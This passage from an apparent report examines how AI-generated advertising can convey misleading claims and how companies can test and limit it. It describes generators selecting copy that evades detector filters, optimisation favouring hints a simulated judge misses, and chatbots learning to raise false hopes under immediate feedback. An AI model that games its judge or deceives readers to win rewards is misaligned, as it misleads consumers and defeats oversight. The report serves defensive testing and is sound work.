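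Meta has tried using an adversarial generator on a related problem. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a filter in which one model summarises an advertisement and its landing page, and another decides from the summaries whether the advertisement is misleading. A third model writes altered summaries of two difficult kinds, misleading ones that look honest and honest ones that look misleading. The team retrained the filter over three rounds and tested it on about 2,000 advertisements with expert-corrected labels. The error rates below follow from the published results.

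| Version of the filter | Honest ads blocked | Misleading ads missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 47.6% | 3.3% |
| Trained on summaries of real ads | 26.9% | 7.1% |
| With generated cases, round 1 | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Round 3 | 19.5% | 6.7% |
| Round 3, with no real misleading ads in training | 22.0% | 6.4% |

After three rounds of training with generated cases, the filter blocked far fewer honest advertisements than it did after ordinary training, and missed slightly fewer misleading ones. The last row is also encouraging for a company with few examples of its own, because that version learned about misleading copy entirely from generated cases. But the team also retrained the summarising model between rounds and didn't test several rounds without generated cases, so the improvement may not be due to the generated cases. The setback in round 2 is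 another reason not to judge retraining by a single round.

The results provide little evidence about implied claims. Under Ahmed and colleagues' prompt, a link is misleading only if the landing page has a different topic, offer or intent from the one the advertisement promises. The advertisement "30 servings, 30 evenings" would pass because it links to a page selling the advertised magnesium powder. In the weighted test set, 22% of the advertisements that the final version passed were misleading. That share would be much lower in a normal stream of advertising, because misleading advertisements outnumber honest ones by more than three to one in the test set.

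### Facing a generator it has not met

A retrained filter will usually do well on copy from the generator that supplied its training examples. It may only have learned patterns specific to that generator, so the company needs to test it on copy from another source.

In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University trained software to detect advertisements that a chatbot slips into its answers. A detector trained on a standard dataset was about 98% accurate on other examples from that dataset, but caught only 33% to 35% of the advertisements that the team's own generator wrote. After retraining on more varied and difficult examples, the best detector caught 89% to 92%.

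The team then had the generator write ten versions of each answer and keep the one that this detector rated least likely to contain an advertisement. The detector's recall was then only 48% to 50%, and it was also 48% on the test set for the research competition the team had entered. A company that had stopped testing after retraining the detector would have reported around 90%.

### Changing the style of the advertisement

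Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested more systematically which changes cause detectors to fail. They too studied advertisements inside chatbot answers, and defined four styles by combining two distinctions from marketing research. An advertisement can promote the product openly (overt) or mention it in passing (covert), and it can appeal to emotion or to reason.

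The researchers trained seven detectors on an existing dataset, whose test portion contains 1,904 answers with an advertisement and 4,316 without. They then rewrote those 1,904 advertisements to make nine new test sets, changing the style, the language models that wrote the text, or both. They kept the product, its selling points, the user's question and the original answer the same, so any change in the results had to come from the style or the models. The table shows recall for three of the detectors.

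| Detector | Original test | New models, overt and emotional | New models, covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, based on which words appear | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, which judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, which labels each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Covert advertisements were significantly harder to detect than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and rational appeals were harder than emotional ones in 20 of 28. Heineking and colleagues suggest that emotional copy is easier to detect because it needs extra vocabulary.

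MiniLM's recall fell by about 7 percentage points when only the generator models changed, by 23 when only the style changed to covert and rational, and by 31 when both changed. A filter test that switches to a newer generator but asks for the same style of copy could therefore miss most of this drop in recall.

The most encouraging result is ModernBERT's recall, which never fell below 98.8% even though the model had seen none of the new styles in training. Recall fell from 97.7% to 80.8% for a version that judged pairs of sentences, so ModernBERT's high recall probably comes partly from reading the whole answer at once. But the researchers didn't have their generators select copy that ModernBERT in particular would miss, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team did this with its own detector, so ModernBERT's worst-case recall could be much lower.

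The study also supports choosing a judge that works differently from the filter, because detectors of the same kind tended to miss the same advertisements. Of the advertisements missed by at least one of the two most similar detectors, an average of 45% were missed by both.

Finding an advertisement is a different task from finding a misleading claim. Heineking and colleagues knew which answers contained advertisements because they had inserted them, so they needed no judge. An advertisement may or may not mislead, whether it is overt or covert. A claim filter is given text already known to be advertising and has to predict what people will believe after reading it. The study is therefore good evidence that changes of style can defeat a detector, but its recall figures don't apply to claim filters.

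### What a clean result proves

If the judge finds nothing misleading in 300 randomly sampled passes, the escape rate for that generator's copy is probably below 1%, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge detects only half of the misleading texts, this upper limit rises to about 2%. For each of the six groups of 50, the limit is about 6% even with a perfect judge.

The generator may also have been too weak to find anything. To check, the company can run it against a copy of the filter with a known fault, such as a missing rule. If the generator doesn't find that fault, its failure against the real filter is little evidence that the filter works. The company can also check the judge by adding to its sample a few advertisements that human readers have already found misleading.

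Even a sound result applies only to the frozen filter, policy and records. *ARGUS* (2026) criticises earlier research on advertisement moderation for assuming that the rules never change. Readers change too, as the British survey on weight-loss injections suggests. The company should therefore repeat the test whenever it adopts a new policy or model, and occasionally when nothing in the system has changed.

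Even an escape rate of 1% may be too high for a company that selects copy by sales, because selection can make rare misleading lines common if they sell better. The company should therefore also have people read the best-selling lines, even if the filter did well in the test.

### Keeping the finds out of the marketing department

A successful test produces advertisements that convey forbidden claims and pass the company's filter. The company also has a generator that can write more of them, and a sales team under pressure would find both useful.

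The Carnegie Mellon project shows how little would have to change to use a detector for evasion. The team built a detector to find hidden advertisements, then used its scores to choose the best-hidden ones, which was the aim of one of the competition's two tasks. The team's other detectors also found the selected advertisements harder to catch. One that had played no part in the selection caught 52–54% of advertisements, down from 83–87%. The detectors had much in common, but a company still shouldn't assume that other filters would catch copy chosen to pass its own.

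Leite and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method, but argue that exposing the weaknesses helps people build better defences. That is a reasonable case for publishing research on fact-checkers, because many organisations need to improve them. A company testing its own filter has less reason to circulate the texts that get past it. The company can give managers the error rates and a description of each kind of failure, while the testing team keeps the texts and the generator on a separate system that records who uses them.

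The generator should also never receive sales data. If it were rewarded for conversions, it would search for misleading copy that passes the filter and sells, which the test is meant to prevent.

The test advertisements also create a legal risk. The FTC presumes that an implied claim matters to buyers if the seller intended it, so the company would struggle to explain a file of advertisements written to convey a forbidden claim if one of them later ran. The testing team can reduce that risk by regularly comparing published copy with the file and investigating any close match.

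## What reduces misleading implication without blocking honest selling?

If misleading copy gets past a company's filter, the company could make the filter stricter, but that would also block more honest copy. It could instead restrict what the generator may write, change how it rewards copy, or check the most widely seen copy. A search found no test of these remedies in a live campaign that also measured what readers believed.

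| Remedy | When it acts | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only claims and pictures approved together | Before generation | Early testing, less variety | A looser version is in commercial use; effect on beliefs unmeasured |
| Select less strongly for sales | During optimisation | Lost sales, some of them honest | Follows from the selection formula; untested |
| Penalise unsupported takeaways | During optimisation | Repeated human tests | Proposal |
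| Count refunds and complaints | During optimisation | Slow, incomplete data | A similar idea worked for a shopping chatbot |
| Audit by audience reached | After selection | Some readers see the copy first | Proposal |
| Tie urgency messages to facts | When the message appears | Accurate live data | Regulators enforce similar rules; effect on beliefs unmeasured |

### Approving claims and pictures together

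The company can approve complete combinations of text and picture and let the generator choose only among those. It might approve "30 servings" beside a picture of the tub but not beside the sleeping woman. Selection for sales would still favour any combination the company approved by mistake, but it couldn't produce a new one.

*Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version called Claim Advisor. The consumer goods company that uses it is apparently Procter & Gamble, where most of the researchers work. The tool's claim log holds legally approved text and pictures, with links to the supporting technical documents. Staff can reuse an entry for a similar version of the product or in another sales channel. Anything new needs technical tests and legal review.

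Claim Advisor checks how well an entry matches a search and how much a claim is likely to appeal to consumers, but not what they would infer from it. The paper also doesn't say whether the log records which text and pictures the company approved together, so a user might combine an approved sentence with an approved photograph and imply something nobody had reviewed.

The tool also writes new claims. Over three rounds of consumer research, the share of claims that counted as highly appealing rose from 20% for human-written claims to 33% and then 100% for generated ones. People apparently compared claims only within each round, so the claims may have become more alike rather than more appealing. In the usual procedure, as Liang and colleagues at Procter & Gamble describe it, only the most appealing claims go on to scientific and legal checks. Reviewers' mistakes therefore matter more, because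 the claims they see have already been selected for appeal.

Testing combinations is expensive. Ten lines of copy and ten pictures make 100 pairs, which would cost $100,000 to test at $1,000 each. Approval can also go out of date as the audience or its knowledge changes.

Asking the generator to be honest would be much cheaper, but the prompts tested in *Deception at Scale* did not significantly reduce deceptive designs.

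### Selecting less strongly

The company can optimise less strongly for sales by trying fewer drafts, stopping training earlier or increasing β, the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the earlier example of a thousand drafts, raising β from 0.25 to 1 would cut the misleading share from 87% to 25%, but the search would also find fewer good honest lines. Weaker selection can't reduce the misleading share below the generator's original 11%, so it works best alongside a remedy that makes misleading drafts less common.

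### Penalising unsupported takeaways

A more direct remedy is to subtract points for false beliefs:

**reward = conversion rate − λ × unsupported takeaway**

The last term is the net percentage of readers who take an unsupported claim from the copy, as estimated by a simulated reader, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the advertisement with the sleeping woman converts at 3% and has an unsupported takeaway of 22 points, while plain copy converts at 2% and has none. With λ at 0.1, the misleading advertisement scores 3 − 2.2 = 0.8 and the plain copy scores 2, so training favours the plain copy. The plain copy scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.045.

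This remedy has the advantage of leaving supported claims alone, since a good sleep trial would remove the penalty.

The simulated reader is the weak point. When it misses a hint about sleep, the copy keeps its full 3 points, so training favours hints that it misses. If the company uses the same model to approve the finished copy, the approval step will miss those hints too, and the measured rate of misleading copy will fall whether or not readers are better off.

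The company therefore needs a second judge, preferably from a different developer, whose verdicts never enter the reward. Engineers can still gradually optimise for this judge's verdicts. If they train 20 versions of the generator and keep the one it scores highest, they are also selecting for misleading copy that it misses. So the company also needs to test copy on people, with new advertisements and respondents each time. If the training judge flags 1% of the copy but the tests show that 9% misleads people, the company should stop relying on the penalty until it has found out why.

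A search found no published test of either a takeaway penalty or separate judges for advertising copy. Baidu's risk-control reward is the closest working system, but its effect on readers' beliefs is unknown.

### Counting refunds and complaints

Refunds and complaints come from customers, so the generator can't reduce them just by satisfying a model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a similar idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rates the chatbot straight after the conversation. Their method has the customer rate it only after learning whether the chosen product meets a requirement, such as an 8K screen, so the chatbot no longer benefits from raising false hopes.

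The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a satisfaction survey at the checkout would not have revealed the problem. The study is good evidence that later feedback can correct a reward that encourages misleading advice. But the purchases were hypothetical and the training outcomes were simulated, so it doesn't show how well real refunds would work.

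Refunds are also a weaker signal for claims that buyers can't easily check, such as better sleep. The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training an AI on feedback from people who see only part of what happened can lead it to behave deceptively.

Refunds also arrive weeks after a sale, and training may favour copy that delays them further. "Give it 60 evenings", for example, would discourage buyers from returning the powder within a 30-day refund period. Complaints help with problems that people notice and care enough to report, but they are too rare to guide training on individual lines.

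Satisfied customers are not a legal defence either. Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMA setback in Emma Sleep case as enforcement order refused* summarises a case that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) brought against an online mattress retailer. The judge rejected the company's argument that its satisfaction figures and consumer awards showed its price claims had misled no one.

### Auditing what people saw

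Once copy is live, a company can pick advertisements to review at random or according to how many views they get. Suppose it has 1,000 advertisements running, and the 50 best-sellers receive 80% of the views, split evenly among them. Twenty of the 1,000 are misleading, and 15 of those are best-sellers. A random sample of 100 advertisements would contain about two misleading ones, even though about 24% of all views are of misleading copy.

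An audit weighted by audience instead draws 100 views at random and examines the advertisement shown in each. About 24 of those views would be of misleading advertisements. Reviewers would read only about 60 different advertisements, because the best-sellers would come up repeatedly. The company also needs to record who saw each advertisement so that it can run copy tests on similar people.

The main drawback is that an audit finds misleading copy only after people have seen it. The company could reduce the harm by reviewing each advertisement at 1,000 views and again at 10,000, before showing it more widely. A sample weighted by views can also miss an advertisement shown to a few hundred seriously ill people, so health claims and advertisements shown to vulnerable groups need separate samples.

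No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of audit for misleading claims. Liu and colleagues at Amazon tried choosing copy for human review from a range of product categories and click rates, but they did this to improve their reviewing model and did not report whether popular copy was more misleading. Regulators are starting to ask for records of what companies displayed. According to Bristows' *Wakeup call for Emma Sleep*, the mattress retailer must give the CMA data on the countdown timers and high-demand messages it showed from June to November 2026.

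### When "412 left" is honest

Urgency is easier to control than efficacy because it depends largely on facts that the company already holds. The system could show the stock figure only if both of these are true:

- Stock divided by usual daily sales is less than three days.
- The next delivery will arrive after the stock runs out.

At five sales a day, 412 tubs would last 82 days, so the message would not appear. At 200 a day they would last about two days, and the message could appear unless a delivery was due first. The three-day limit is a choice, and a copy test could show whether shoppers expect a shorter or longer wait.

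The CMA's *Urgency and price reduction claims*, a set of examples from 2023, supports the condition about deliveries. It treats a low-stock message as likely to mislead if the seller will soon have more. The same principle rules out listing ten tubs at a time while keeping the rest in a warehouse. The company should also measure usual sales on days without the message, since the message may speed up sales enough to justify showing it.

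A rule for claims of high demand has to use sales and stock, not just views. Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) describes a message on Emma Sleep's website that read "High Demand!" and reported 6,458 views of a mattress in 24 hours. The company sold seven that day and had normal stock. Some versions of the site showed such messages after as few as two visits. A threshold based on views would have allowed the message with the 6,458 figure, although shoppers had no reason to hurry.

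Deadlines can follow a similar rule. In May 2026 the company accepted a court order that bars a countdown timer if the same or a substantially similar offer runs within 28 days of the timer's end, or 21 days for Black Friday sales. Software could check the planned prices before showing a timer, then check the actual prices afterwards to catch offers that continued anyway. In October the CMA fined the furniture retailer Wayfair £4.8 million over one-day deals after finding that many products cost the same or less once the deadline had passed.

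Meeting a numerical threshold doesn't guarantee that a message is lawful. In July 2026 the High Court refused to order Emma Sleep to sell at least one mattress at full price for every two sold at a discount advertised against that price. Stephenson Harwood's *Discount claims after Emma Sleep* explains that sales ratios are relevant but don't settle whether the average consumer is likely to be deceived. The dispute was about "was/now" prices, but the reasoning probably also applies to claims about stock.

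A company could also drop urgency messages altogether. Emma Sleep says it removed its low-stock and high-demand alerts. This is simple and safe, but it withholds useful information from customers who wouldn't want to miss the last mattress. The law doesn't require it. RPC's *CMA open letter to businesses on urgency and price reduction claims* points out that a true statement that only five are left is not in itself unlawful.

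### The case against stricter filters

Amazon's results show how many acceptable texts a stricter filter can block. When Liu and colleagues moved from their usual thresholds to the strictest, the system lost about 47 acceptable texts for every extra unacceptable one it caught. Only about 14% of the human reviewers' rejections were for overclaiming, so the ratio for implied claims could be higher or lower.

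Some of the copy that filters block would have helped shoppers. "200 mg in every serving" lets shoppers compare powders, and a filter that blocked it because it might imply superiority would deprive them of that information. Vague praise, or puffery, is less informative but does little harm, so banning it would make advertisements duller without correcting many false beliefs.

Blocking honest copy can make the remaining copy more misleading. In the selection example, one honest line that converted at 4% cut the misleading share from 87% to 59%. If a stricter filter blocked that line and missed the hints about sleep, the share would return to 87%. A company should therefore check which honest lines its filter blocks, starting with the ones that would sell best.

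Small sellers bear the highest costs relative to their sales. If the magnesium company earns £5 on each tub, a £1,000 copy test uses up the profit on 200 tubs, but the same test would take a tiny share of a national brand's profit. Urgency thresholds can also work badly for small sellers. A potter who sells one bowl a week and has two left would fail the three-day test, although "2 left" is useful and true if she doesn't plan to make more. The rule needs an exception for goods that the seller won't replace.

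Sellers could share the cost of testing common cues by running each test once and publishing the results, much as the FTC did with "up to" claims for windows. Advertising platforms have the data and money to run such tests, but they earn more when people click. A regulator or trade body would have less reason to overlook a misleading cue that sells well.
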